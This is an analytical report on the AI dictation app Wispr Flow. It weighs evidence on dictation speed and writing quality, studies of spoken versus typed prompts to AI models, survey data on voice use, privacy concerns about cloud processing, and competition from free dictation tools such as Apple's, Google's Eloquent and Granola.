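At the 2.7% error rate that Wispr reports for Canto-2, the message would take 67 seconds by speech, which is 1.8 times as fast as typing. Even with no errors, speech would be three times as fast, not four.

The assumption of 10 seconds per correction is plausible but may be too high. In Foley's experiment, trials with corrections took 10.7 seconds longer on average than trials without them. But that figure covers both speech and typing, and both composing and copying, and one trial could include several corrections. If each correction took five seconds, 16 corrections would be needed to cancel the advantage.

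The break-even point also depends heavily on how fast the person types. The other assumptions are unchanged in this table:

| Typing speed | Time to type 100 words | Corrections that cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 26 words a minute (slowest tenth on keyboards) | 231 seconds | 19 |
| 38 words a minute (two thumbs on a phone) | 158 seconds | 12 |
| 78 words a minute (fastest tenth on keyboards) | 77 seconds | Just under 4 |
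| 120 words a minute | 50 seconds | 1 |

Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* notes that some people in Dhakal's study typed more than 120 words a minute. They would gain almost nothing from dictation unless it was nearly error-free.

Preparation time lowers the break-even point further. Foley's participants took 5.7 seconds longer to prepare a spoken sentence than a typed one. If this delay occurred once per message, speech would still be slightly faster after seven corrections. But a 100-word message is as long as eight or nine of their sentences, and a delay for each one would add 49 seconds. Three corrections would then use up nearly all of speech's remaining advantage. People may plan later sentences while they speak, so the total delay is probably between 5.7 and 49 seconds.

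Software that removes fillers and false starts can make dictation faster than typing. Suppose a message contains six of these speech errors and the software also mishears three words. Without cleanup, the message needs nine corrections and takes 130 seconds, slightly longer than typing. If cleanup removes all six speech errors and adds no mistakes, the time falls to 70 seconds. A careful user still has to read the result, which takes another 25 seconds at an assumed 240 words a minute. That brings the total to 95 seconds, about 1.3 times as fast as typing.

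As errors become rarer, checking for them can take longer than fixing them. A Wispr Flow page about a podcast with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman reports that users send 89% of messages without edits, up from about 45% earlier in the year. If each of the other messages needs three corrections, that improvement cuts the average time per message from 57 seconds to 43. Rereading every message would add 25 seconds to each, more than the 14 seconds saved. Users can therefore get close to a threefold gain only if they trust Flow enough to send messages without checking them.

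### Whether the writing is as good

There is little good evidence on quality, because recent experiments mostly compare one way of dictating with another. Rambler, a 2024 research tool, transcribes speech and cleans it up with a language model. It also lets the writer split the text by topic, merge passages, view summaries of different lengths and give the model instructions for rewriting.

In the first laboratory study of Rambler, 12 people each dictated two articles on a tablet, one with Rambler and one with a plain dictation editor plus ChatGPT. *Rambler in the Wild* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts that 10 of the 12 preferred Rambler. The quality of the finished articles did not differ significantly, either in the writers' own ratings or on an automatic measure of fluency. The dictated articles scored higher on that measure than a sample of ordinary blog posts, but their writers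 had a language model to help them revise, so the study cannot separate the effect of speaking from that of the AI help.

Yang and colleagues then followed 12 academic and creative writers, none of them native English speakers, for up to ten days. Each wrote at least three pieces of 500 words or more with Rambler, and they did more than half of the writing on phones. They tended to dictate an outline and expand it for academic work or writing for other people, but for diaries and other personal writing they often said everything at once and organised it afterwards.

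One participant answered a letter by dictating five short points, and the model then expanded each from one sentence to about five. This may be an efficient way to write a letter, but the participant could also have typed the points. The study had no group that typed, so it shows how people write with such a tool but cannot show whether speech made them faster or better writers.

*StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people whose hands and eyes are busy, for instance because they are cooking or walking. The tool asks spoken questions about what the user wants to write and turns the answers into a draft. The paper reports that 25 people wrote and answered emails while standing still and while walking, and that the tool did significantly better than Microsoft Word's dictation and ChatGPT's voice mode. The study had no typing condition, which makes sense for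 people whose hands are busy, but it therefore doesn't show whether the same people should dictate at a desk.

The paper *Voice Interaction With Conversational AI Could Facilitate Thoughtful Reflection and Substantive Revision* proposes comparing spoken and typed conversations with AI about a draft. The hypothesis is that speech will reduce mental effort and encourage writers to rethink larger parts of their text, but the paper reports no results. A fair test of dictated writing would give people who speak and people who type the same AI help, then have judges rate the texts without knowing which were dictated.

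### Spoken prompts to AI

Kraning and Crook argue that speech lets people tell an AI model more of what they mean. Several participants in *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) said that typing makes them shorten and structure a message, while speaking feels more natural. They also felt less need to polish their words for a machine. These impressions from interviews do not show that the longer requests produced better results.

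The largest recent comparison comes from a first-year programming course. *Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) studied 919 students at the University of Auckland who had to describe small programming tasks so that an AI model would write working code. The students could speak or type. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech without a cleanup step, and students could edit the transcript before sending it. The researchers checked whether the code from the first prompt worked.

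| Task | Typed | Spoken and edited | Spoken and unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers in a list | 52% | 38% | 35% |
| Add up the even numbers | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| Find the last zero | 36% | 26% | 31% |

Unedited spoken prompts did significantly worse than typed ones on the first two tasks, though not on the third. They were 7 to 21% longer, but the extra words did not lead to better code. Riegel and colleagues suggest that editing may bring spoken prompts up to the level of typed ones, because the difference between edited spoken prompts and typed ones was not statistically significant. But only 26 to 35 students per task edited a spoken prompt, and on the first task they did hardly better than students who sent the transcript unchanged. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

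The students also chose their own method, and 88.5% only typed. Those who spoke may have differed in programming skill, accent or interest in the task, so the results cannot show that speaking caused the lower success rate. The researchers call for a controlled study. They also note that the tasks were short and simple, which gave students little chance to benefit from the detail that speech is supposed to encourage.

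The students' comments cast some doubt on the idea that typing is what holds people back. One wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed". This student found it easier to think while typing, because they could still revise earlier parts of the sentence. Another found that, when speaking, they thought more about what the code had to do. Among the comments the researchers analysed in detail, 44 said typing helped with planning and thinking, while only 6 said speech did and 17 said speech got in the way.

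Earlier research on mental effort is also mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Rzepka and colleagues, as summarised by Riegel and colleagues, people who searched by voice reported less effort and more enjoyment than people who typed, although the result depended on how specific the goal was. In a 2024 experiment by Korkmaz and colleagues, participants tried every combination of spoken and written input and output with a virtual agent. Speaking and getting a written answer could be very efficient, but participants liked it less than typing and reading, which gave them more control. This weakens the case for Rastrow's "voice in, UI out", although his interfaces would show more than text.

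No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to speak or type requests to one of the leading AI assistants and then scored the answers. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, approached the question by simulation. They took written test questions and had a language model rewrite them as people might say them. They also made versions that imitate the cleanup in dictation apps, and others with typing errors. Then they gave all the versions to five small open models. The table shows the average results for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems:

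| Version of the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text | 71.8% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 67.6% |
| Conversational speech | 66.1% |
| Conversational speech, fillers removed | 65.6% |
| Speech with tighter wording, in the original order | 65.2% |
| Speech compressed into textbook style | 45.5% |

Removing fillers did not help the models, and compressing the speech lowered their accuracy by far the most. Part of that drop occurred because compression changed what some questions meant. But across all six tests in the study, compression reduced the models' accuracy by about 15% even when the researchers counted only questions whose meaning another model judged to be unchanged. On the two multiple-choice tests, spoken wording lowered accuracy by about as much as typing errors did.

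One of the models could also reason at length before answering. Reasoning almost eliminated the harm from typing errors but hardly reduced the harm from conversational speech, and it worsened the results for compressed questions. A model can usually work out what a misspelled word should be, but it cannot recover a condition that the cleanup step deleted.

No human spoke in this study, and Hu and colleagues warn against assuming that the most capable assistants would show losses of the same size. A small model also did most of the rewriting, and Flow's cleanup may be considerably better. The results still give Wispr a reason to clean up prompts less heavily than emails. Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools to remove as little as possible and keep the structure of what the user said.

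## How people use voice input in daily work

Experiments show how fast people can speak, but not whether they keep dictating once they are back at their own desks. In November 2025, Wispr told Mehta that after three months its average user writes more than 50% of their characters through Flow. If that were true of office workers in general, speech would already have replaced much of their typing.

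But the figure covers people who chose a dictation app, and perhaps only those who kept it. Someone who gives up in the second week has no third month to measure. If Wispr left such people out, and they now dictate nothing, the average for everyone who started is:

average for all starters = share still using Flow × average among those who stay

Suppose that those who stay enter exactly half of their characters by voice:

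| Still using Flow after three months | Average for all starters |
|---|---|
| 90% | 45% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 15% |

Wispr also claimed 70% retention over 12 months. If that rate counts everyone who installed Flow, at least 70% were still using it after three months, and the average across everyone who started was 35% or more. If it counts only people who had already dictated for a few weeks, that average could be much lower.

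The word "average" is also ambiguous. Suppose one user dictates 900 of 1,000 characters and another dictates 2,000 of 10,000. Their shares are 90% and 20%, which average 55%, but together they dictated only 26% of their characters.

Even if the 50% figure is accurate, it does not mean that people type half as much as before. Someone who types as many emails as ever and now dictates an equal amount of text to an AI model would reach 50%. Wispr has not disclosed how it counts characters typed without Flow, whether the figure includes phones, or how many users it covers.

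### How much chatbot use is spoken

Chatbot users in general are a better test of Kraning's claim about prompts, because most of them never sought out a dictation app. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Of the roughly 1,360 who used a chatbot at least once a week, 86.6% mainly used text, 11.8% used text and voice about equally, and 1% (about 14 people) mainly used voice. The participants came from an online research platform, so they were probably more at ease with technology than the average adult.

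The survey is good evidence that few people hold spoken conversations with chatbots, but weaker evidence on how many dictate their prompts. The question was about text or voice "replies", and a follow-up covered whether the voice was male or female, so many participants probably thought of the chatbot's replies. Someone who dictates every prompt and reads the answers could truthfully have chosen "mainly text".

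*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 69.6% of the participants in a randomised trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial. During it, participants given a voice chatbot used it for about 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those given a text chatbot. The voice users may have spent more time because they enjoyed it more, but listening to an answer also takes longer than reading it.

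Google's figures look far more favourable to speech. Google reported in August 2026 that 63% of users talk to its Gemini chatbot (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). Search Engine Journal (2026) notes that Google did not explain how it measured this or over what period. A person who speaks to Gemini once may count as much as one who speaks to it all day.

Chadha and Saini (2026), in *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia*, report that people in six countries used voice alone for only 10% of their Gemini prompts. Voice, photos and video together made up more than 40%. People who talk to Gemini would speak only about 16% of their prompts if the 63% and the 10% described the same group and they sent as many prompts as everyone else. Almost three quarters of the requests in Southeast Asia came from mobile devices, where typing is slow, so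 the spoken share on computers may be even lower.

Some of this speech is also a habit carried over from older voice assistants. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Gemini has been displacing Google Assistant, which Google planned to shut down on Android phones in September 2026. People who used to ask Assistant to set a timer now ask Gemini, and they may well type their longer requests.

OpenAI could answer much of the question of how people use voice in ChatGPT, but it has published little. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) compares countries by their use of several ChatGPT tools, and India is above the global median for every tool measured except Voice Mode. The report does not give the share of messages that people speak, in India or anywhere else.

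There is even less evidence on voice-to-outcome. Google says Gemini can carry out tasks, such as booking a ride, in more than 40 apps. According to Search Engine Journal, the feature works only on certain phones in the United States and South Korea, and Google tells users to supervise it closely. Google has not published how often people use the feature or how often they do so by voice.

### What office workers prefer

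The most relevant workplace study is *Beyond the keyboard*, published in 2025 by Jabra, which sells headsets. Researchers at the London School of Economics had 171 knowledge workers use generative AI by voice and by text, and only 14% preferred voice. With so few participants, the true share among similar workers could plausibly be from 9% to 19%. Older participants were more willing than younger ones to use voice for work.

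From this result, Jabra predicts that voice will be a mainstream way to use AI at work by 2028. It relies on Everett Rogers' model of how innovations spread, in which the first 2.5% of people are "innovators" and the next 13.5% are "early adopters". Jabra treats 13.5% as a threshold that voice has just crossed, but the two groups add up to 16%, so 14% still falls among the early adopters. People who state a preference for voice in a study also may not use it regularly. Jabra illustrates its forecast with smartphones and Netflix, which both succeeded, and leaves out products that stalled after reaching a similar share.

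In the same study, people who preferred voice scored 5.5 out of 10 on some tasks, compared with 6.9 for people who preferred typing. Jabra blames inaccurate speech recognition and the difficulty of expressing thoughts aloud. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as experience with AI. Participants' trust in AI rose by 33% when they spoke to it, which may not be a benefit if their results got worse.

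Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans for *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*. About a third said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them, and 56% named speed as an advantage of speech over typing. But the leading chatbots already had voice modes. Respondents who said they would use chatbots more either did not know about these modes or had not found them good enough to use, so their answers do not reliably predict what they will do.

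A survey by ClickUp, which promotes voice input, supports Kraning's view that people struggle to tell AI what they want. Only 20% of workers said they consistently give an AI model the full context. ClickUp attributes this to the effort of typing. That is plausible, but Riegel's programming students gave longer instructions when they spoke and did not get better code.

People who expect speech to replace typing at work often still expect messages to be read as text. In Fortune's *Gen Alpha won't ever have to write an email* (2025), an academic named Cavarretta predicts that workers will increasingly speak their messages and AI will turn them into text, because colleagues would rather scan an email than play a recording. Speech would then replace typing but not the text box, a use that Flow already supports.

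### Long instructions and first drafts

Press reports show what kinds of work people dictate, but not how many people dictate. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal described start-ups where staff talk to their computers all day. According to Allwork.Space's *AI dictation tools turn offices into louder, more vocal workspaces* (2026), early adopters dictate most of their writing and coding and type only for occasional edits. Digital Today describes engineers at the credit card company Ramp who wear gaming headsets to talk to AI assistants. The Allwork.Space and Digital Today articles both relay the Journal's reporting, so they do not confirm each other. Journalists also visit such offices because they are unusual.

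Software engineers are early adopters of voice input, even though code is hard to say aloud. The Week's *The changing sounds of the office* explains that they speak instructions to tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which then write the code. Their work has moved from symbols to ordinary sentences, which are much easier to dictate. Compare the Cloud's *Why Your Keyboard Isn't Going Anywhere* argues that nobody can dictate curly brackets efficiently.

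One user's account shows why speech might help here even if it saves little time. *Wispr Flow: talking to agents instead of Enter-Enter-Enter* (2026), an article on the German product blog nurguteszeug, describes sessions in which a coding agent asks more than 70 questions, each with suggested answers. The blogger tended to accept option A as close enough when typing, but when speaking spent ten seconds explaining why none of the options fitted, and thought the agent's work improved as a result. The article carries a referral link to Wispr, and nobody else judged the work. Still, the alternative to speaking in such sessions is often to write nothing, a situation that Riegel's short programming tasks did not test.

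mrktcorrect's *Wispr Flow review, what 90 days of voice dictation actually replaces* reports 107,125 dictated words at an average of 154 words a minute, with 62% going into AI prompts. If that total covers the 90 days in the title, the reviewer dictated about 1,190 words a day, which takes less than eight minutes. Typing them at 52 words a minute, the average in Dhakal's study, would take about 23 minutes, so Flow saved the reviewer at most about 15 minutes a day, before subtracting any time spent on preparation and corrections. The site promotes Flow to its readers, so the reviewer is probably keener on it than most customers.

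People also commonly dictate first drafts. MacSparky's *Why Dictation is Easier and More Relevant* describes its writer's habit of dictating more than he needs and then editing ruthlessly. People who work this way don't need every sentence to be right the first time, so recognition errors matter less to them than to someone dictating a finished email.

Dictation speeds up long texts more than short ones. A reviewer for the meeting software company tl;dv, who used Flow for two weeks, found Wispr's claim of fourfold speed convincing for emails and documents but saw a smaller gain for short replies (*Wispr Flow Review*). This fits Foley's finding that people take longer to prepare a spoken sentence than a typed one. Other estimates are lower even for longer texts. Compare the Cloud estimates dictation speed at 70 to 90 words a minute after corrections, about twice its figure for typing, and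 The Week also describes dictation as twice as fast.

### People who find typing difficult

Comparisons with an average typist aren't relevant to someone who cannot use a keyboard. Wispr's founders told Garfinkle that Flow helps people with ADHD, dyslexia, quadriplegia and blindness. Kothari said a friend's blind father uses Flow to send messages because Siri made too many mistakes for him to trust it. These examples from the people who sell Flow show that it can matter a great deal to a person, but they are not independent evidence.

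Figures on how many people use speech for these reasons are poor. HRreview's *The top 3 ways voice AI is increasing productivity at work* describes a survey of more than 800 British office workers who use voice AI. A quarter had additional needs such as dyslexia, dyspraxia, hearing loss or visual impairment. But the survey covered turning audio into text in general, and a deaf employee, for example, may use such software only to read what colleagues say in a meeting. Because everyone surveyed already used voice AI, the result also does not show what share of dyslexic or blind workers use it.

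People with repetitive strain injuries may be a larger market for voice input. An article in Compare the Cloud estimates that 450,000 British workers have these injuries in their arms or hands and lose five million working days a year to them, or about 11 days each. Dictation could spare some of them from typing, but the article doesn't estimate how many working days this would save.

Holtermann and colleagues cite research suggesting that speech can also make AI easier to use for older people and people with limited literacy. But they found that models that process a voice recording directly, rather than a transcript, can stereotype speakers by gender. They gave eight such models, all current in November 2025, recordings of men and women saying the same things, and asked which of two jobs or adjectives fitted the speaker. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the stereotypically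 male job over the female one were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the researchers gave the model the same words as text, with a typically male or female name attached, the ratio was about 1.3.

The test was artificial, since people rarely ask an assistant to guess their profession, and three of the eight models showed no significant bias. The result still matters for Rastrow's plan to do without the transcript. A transcript loses useful tone, but it also removes pitch and accent, which a model could use to treat speakers differently. Holtermann and colleagues asked people how they would react to a voice system that inferred their gender or ethnicity, and 43.6% said they would avoid it. Strong concern was about five times as common among people who had never used a chatbot as among daily users, so the new users that speech is supposed to bring to AI may be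 the hardest to persuade.

### Talking in an open office

Several participants in Jabra's study worried about being overheard or distracting their colleagues. One said they would rather type in an open-plan office because speaking made them more conscious of what they were saying. The nurguteszeug writer, an enthusiast, uses Flow at home but would not talk to a laptop in a packed office.

The Week reports that people who dictate at work keep their voices low and wear headphones to block out their neighbours' dictation, and Allwork.Space adds that some move to another room for longer texts. Some also keep dictating at home. Landymore's *Husband Alarmed as Wife Starts Whispering Quietly to Her Computer* retells a Wall Street Journal anecdote about a woman who now talks to her computer "all the time".

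New Atlas' *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* describes $250 earbuds from a start-up called Subtle, designed to pick up whispers and separate the wearer's voice from a crowd. Subtle claims they make up to five times fewer errors in noisy places than Apple's AirPods Pro 3 combined with an OpenAI model. Better microphones let people speak more quietly, but people nearby may still overhear a salary or a client's name.

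The effect of more people dictating is hard to predict. Jabra expects the embarrassment to fade once colleagues and managers do it too, which seems right. But each additional speaker also makes the room noisier, so dictating is harder when twenty people do it at once than when one person murmurs in a quiet office. Wispr writes that its users already dictate in busy offices, often with other voices in the background, a condition in which Canto fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

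Some tasks would be awkward to dictate even in a private room. To change "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in a finished email, a typist clicks on the word and replaces it, while a speaker first has to tell the software which word to change or select it by hand. The nurguteszeug writer still types short commands. A single wrong digit in a figure can be serious, and the surrounding sentence may not reveal the error. Accountants and analysts, who spend much of the day in spreadsheets, therefore have less use for dictation than people who write long messages.

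### Complaints before the funding round

In July 2026, less than a month before it announced the Series B, Wispr publicly asked its critics what was wrong with Flow. More than 700 people responded, according to *Wispr Flow asked its haters what was wrong* (Vargas, 2026). Wispr's first visible change was modest. It moved the Flow Bar, the app's on-screen control on computers. Vargas wrote at the time that broader improvements in reliability were still unproven.

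Seven hundred replies provide little evidence of how common the problems were. If Flow had three million users, about one in 4,300 replied, and Wispr had specifically invited unhappy users to respond. Reviews on Product Hunt, a site where people rate new software, are biased towards praise because early enthusiasts tend to gather there. Before the round, 67 reviewers gave Flow an average of 4.7 out of 5. Their main complaints were uneven reliability on Windows, heavy processor and memory use, a fiddly setup, and too few options for things like mathematics and shortcut keys.

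Some users also complained that Flow had become worse. The number of replies and the reviews can't establish this, because a growing company gets more complaints even if its product stays the same. Crash rates and failed dictations over time would be much better evidence, but Wispr has not published them. Wispr says the share of messages sent without edits rose from about 45% to 89%, which suggests Flow improved. But that measure could miss the failures that annoy people most, such as when Flow freezes and there may be no text to edit.

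Wispr's largest changes since then have been the two Canto models, which address misheard words and names. A more accurate model does not by itself resolve people's other complaints, such as the app's memory use and how smoothly it runs on Windows.

### Screen context and cloud processing

Reviewers of Flow mention privacy less often than productivity. On Product Hunt, they applied the label "privacy concerns" five times and "productivity boost" 23 times. But people who avoided the app over privacy worries would not have reviewed it. In separate research that Jabra cites, 33% of knowledge workers named security as a barrier to using AI.

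Part of the worry is that Flow sends speech to the cloud and has no option to transcribe on the user's own computer. The nurguteszeug writer accepts this for ordinary work but advises people with highly sensitive material to think about it first. The New Atlas reporter uses Handy, a free program that can transcribe without sending speech to the cloud, but praises it for its keyboard shortcut and unlimited free use rather than for privacy.

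If a lawyer dictates a two-line reply with Context Awareness still on and a client's letter open in the same window, Flow may send parts of the letter along with the recording. The lawyer can switch the feature off, but has to know about it, and Flow may then get more names wrong.

Asked about privacy, Garg told Garfinkle that such tools depend entirely on trust, and that privacy and security are "the foundation for earning ambient access to your life". This fairly describes what Wispr needs, but it does not answer either objection. It also suggests that the company will ask for more access in future. Software that arranges a meeting or answers a customer needs much more information about its user's work than software that spells "Bryan" correctly.

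None of these complaints includes evidence that anyone's dictations were leaked or misused. They also come only from people who could choose whether to use the app. In a busy office, a microphone can also pick up the person at the next desk, who may have no Wispr account and no settings to change.

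## Rival products and free dictation

People who object to Flow's price or its cloud processing have plenty of alternatives, many of them free. *Granola and Wispr are fighting for your Fn key* (Mehta, 2026) links each of the 20 words in one sentence to a different voice product. Apple, Google and Microsoft can give dictation away because it makes their devices and software more attractive. Granola can do so because it sells a notetaker. Their behaviour suggests that voice input is worth offering, but it isn't evidence that many people will pay for it separately.

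### What the large companies offer

In June, Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri and a new dictation system that adds capitals, punctuation and formatting while the user speaks. TechCrunch's *Apple introduces systemwide dictation* (2026) reports that the feature is part of the keyboard, so it works across apps, and that Apple based the underlying model on Google's Gemini. Apple's September release notes for iOS 27, reprinted in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), list the more accurate dictation for the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and later models.

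Older and cheaper iPhones don't get the advanced dictation feature because its model is very large for a phone. MacRumors' *Advanced AI Dictation Not Enabled by Default in iOS 27 Beta* (2026) puts the model at 20 billion parameters. Even if Apple compressed each parameter to four bits, it would take up 10 gigabytes (GB), nearly all the memory of a 12 GB phone. Apple therefore keeps the model in the phone's slower flash storage. A small routing component picks the parts that suit each request, so only one to four billion parameters are active at a time, which would need 0.5 to 2 GB at four bits each. The feature still requires 12 GB of memory, which excludes the standard iPhone 17. In the June test version, users also had to find the setting and turn it on.

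Google offers voice typing in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and has a separate dictation app called Eloquent. The Next Web's *Google’s free offline dictation app* describes the iPhone version, which removes filler words, works offline and can import names and terms from the user's recent Gmail messages. It can also send text to Gemini for cleanup if the user allows it. Google's *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop*, a post for developers about its open Gemma models, introduces a Mac version that runs entirely on the computer and works in any application. Eloquent may therefore be partly a demonstration of those models.

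According to Sacra's *Wispr needs superior cross-platform accuracy*, Microsoft's Fluid Dictation corrects grammar and punctuation and removes filler words on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor.

| Tool | Where it works | What happens to the speech | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's new dictation | Recent iPhones, iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory | The device transcribes, punctuates and formats it | Included |
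| Google Eloquent | iPhone and Mac | The device transcribes it and removes fillers | Free, no word limit |
| Microsoft Fluid Dictation | Copilot+ PCs | The computer corrects grammar and removes fillers | Included |
| Wispr Flow | Mac, Windows, iPhone and Android | Wispr's servers transcribe it and clean it up | Free up to weekly limits, then $12 to $15 a month |
| Willow for iPhone | Any app, through a keyboard | Willow removes fillers and formats the text | Free, no word limit |
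| Granola | Any app | Granola turns it into polished text | Free, no word limit |
| BetterWispr | Mac | The Mac transcribes it and removes fillers and false starts | Free, open source |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Next Web lists among the companies working on voice input, compete with Flow for a narrower use. A chatbot with its own microphone button already takes spoken prompts, but it doesn't help someone writing an email in another program. For that, OpenAI and Anthropic would need the same access to other apps that Wispr needs, and they don't own an operating system either.

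### Word limits and the cost of free users

Flow runs on more systems than any other tool in the table, but it is the only one that limits free dictation. Its limits on phones have tightened this year. AI Productivity's *Wispr Flow Pricing 2026* (2026), a price guide from April, lists 1,000 free words a week on the iPhone and unlimited words on Android. By late 2026, the weekly limits were 750 words on the iPhone, or five minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, and 3,000 words on Android.

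*You no longer need Willow’s Pro plan for unlimited AI dictation* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Willow removed the limit on free iPhone dictation in July.

This difference is partly due to where the speech is processed. When a phone or laptop does the transcription, the developer pays nothing for each additional word. Wispr pays for each word, so lower limits reduce its costs and give people a reason to subscribe, but also a reason to try Willow or Eloquent.

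So far, competition from free products has not forced Wispr to lower its list price. Pro cost $15 a month in both April and late November. If Wispr had to halve the yearly-billing price from $12 to $6 a month, it would need about 1.4 million subscribers instead of 694,000 to bring in $100 million a year.

### How open models let small developers compete

Operating systems let any app detect a shortcut, record sound and paste text. Transcription used to be the obstacle to building a dictation app, because training a speech recognition model from scratch takes an enormous number of recordings.

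Developers can now download a finished model instead. OpenAI has released its Whisper models for anyone to run, and the chipmaker Nvidia has done the same with Parakeet. BetterWispr, a free imitation of Flow, offers nine built-in models from the Whisper and Parakeet families and from Apple. One of the Parakeet models covers 25 languages. The app also spells names the user's way and applies a different style in each program, both selling points of Flow. It needs no account, and with the built-in models the speech stays on the Mac.

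BetterWispr also includes a notetaker. It labels sound from the microphone "Me" and sound from other apps "Them", so it doesn't need to tell voices apart, but everyone else on a call shares one label. A language model running on the Mac writes the summary.

AI has also made the rest of the app easier to build, because a developer can have a model write much of the code. Mehta thinks a dictation app is easy to build this way but hard to scale. One reader replied by describing a Mac app they had built, which uses downloaded models to transcribe meetings, videos and voice memos. In a post that Carey quotes, Deedy Das of Menlo argues that such products only look simple and that dictation hides "a ton of this complexity under the hood".

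Das has a point about large companies, which need support, security reviews and one version that works on thousands of computers. An individual needs much less, and free apps are no longer confined to one operating system. Spokenly, another small competitor, advertises free, unlimited local transcription and works on Mac, Windows, Linux, iPhone and Android. Users who want a more powerful cloud model can enter their own access key and pay the model's provider directly. Superwhisper also lets users run local models or enter their own keys.

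### Why few people used free dictation

Kraning's claim that almost nobody uses free dictation is hard to check because operating system companies rarely publish how many people dictate. Even if it is true, the reason he gives, that a mere feature cannot act on what the speaker intends, does little to explain why people use Flow. If people had ignored free dictation because it only returned text, they should have ignored Flow too.

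Kraning may count cleanup as acting on intent, since turning "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" into "Wednesday" requires some understanding of the speaker. In that case, his explanation is much more plausible, but only for the past, because several free tools now clean up speech too.

Low use has two simpler possible explanations. Free dictation may have been too poor to save any time, or most people may not want to dictate however well it works. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 beta has new and improved dictation software* supports the first. Before trying Apple's new system, its reporter avoided dictation where possible, because editing the jumbled results took too long to make dictation worthwhile. The worries about being overheard in Jabra's study support the second, and better software would not remove them.

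The new free tools make it possible to distinguish these explanations:

| What happens as free tools improve | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Free dictation grows and Flow loses customers | Poor quality held people back, and free tools are now good enough |
| Free dictation grows and Flow keeps growing | Poor quality held people back, and many will still pay for something better |
| Free dictation barely grows | Demand is low outside a committed minority |

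Only the second outcome clearly supports Wispr's valuation. In the third, Flow could still be a good business, but its market would be much smaller than its investors expect.

Apple's memory requirement creates a useful comparison. Owners of the iPhone 17 Pro can use the new dictation, and owners of the standard iPhone 17 cannot. One could estimate its effect on how much people dictate like this:

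effect = change among Pro owners − change among standard owners

Suppose Pro owners dictated 4% of their words before the update and 7% afterwards, while standard owners went from 4% to 5%. The new feature would account for about two percentage points of the Pro owners' increase. The estimate would be too low if many Pro owners never turned the feature on, and it could be wrong if the two groups' habits were already changing at different rates. Apple does not appear to have published such figures.

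Apple did compare the new dictation system with its old one, and MacRumors reports that human judges preferred the new one overall in 44.7% of cases and the old one in 17.6%. They presumably had no preference in the other 37.7%. The new system is clearly better, but in more than half of the comparisons, judges did not prefer it.

Early users also found Apple's new dictation improved but not good enough to replace Flow. In Birchtree's *Advanced Dictation is off by default in iOS 27*, a blogger planned to use it more often but still rated it below Aqua Voice and Flow on the Mac. In *Replacing Ai dictation keyboards with smarter dictation inios 27*, on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, one person who dictated a post on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and left it unedited found the new dictation far less irritating than the old system but nowhere near as accurate as Flow.

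These comments fit the view that quality was the problem. But they come from people who already wanted to dictate, so they aren't evidence about everyone else. They also date from the test versions of iOS 27 in June and July.

Flow's own growth is better evidence that quality matters, because most of its users could have used free dictation instead. Wispr announced on 30 October that people had transcribed 100 billion words with Flow, up from more than 60 billion on 17 August. That is about 40 billion words in 74 days, or 540 million a day. It would take about 450,000 people to produce that daily total if each dictated as much as mrktcorrect's reviewer, some 1,190 words a day.

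However, the two totals may not count the same thing. In August, Kothari referred to words people had *written* with Flow, while the October announcement refers to words *transcribed*, which could include meetings. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, more than that reviewer dictates in a week. If Wispr counts meetings, its new notetaker could account for much of the increase.

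### The notetaker and the Fn key

Wispr launched its notetaker on 5 August 2026. Sharma (2026) reports in *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about* that the notetaker identifies speakers by name, summarises meetings and answers questions about conversations the user missed. It also imports notes from Granola with one click, so Wispr was trying to make it easy for Granola's customers to switch.

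Wispr's free version resembles Granola's. Wonder Tools' *Meet Granola AI* describes a free plan with unlimited meeting summaries and 30 days of history, and a $14 monthly plan with a full archive and connections to AI tools. Wispr also advertises unlimited free meetings with 30 days of history, though the same page also mentions a weekly limit. Wispr includes its connection to Claude and ChatGPT in the free plan.

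Granola responded with its own voice typing feature in the last week of October. Agarwal (2026), in *Granola’s new voice typing feature lets you ditch the keyboard*, describes it as free and usable for emails, Slack messages and AI prompts. Granola advertised "Unlimited words, for free".

The two apps then conflicted because both responded to the Fn key, the usual shortcut for dictation on a Mac. When someone with both installed held it down and spoke, each app recorded the speech and pasted its own version, so the text appeared twice. Assigning a different key to one of the apps solves the problem.

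Wispr emailed users step-by-step instructions for turning off voice typing in Granola. By the evening of 29 October, recipients were making fun of the email on X. One of them, Sumanth Puram, wrote, "I didn't even know Granola had that feature." He had turned it on and cancelled his Flow subscription. Mehta's screenshot of the post shows 82,500 views and about 1,360 likes.

Puram's post shows how easily an individual customer can leave Flow. Flow pastes its text into other programs, so someone who leaves has no documents to move. Puram already had Granola installed and only had to change a setting. He lost his Flow dictionary and any advantage Flow had in quality, and neither was worth $12 or $15 a month to him.

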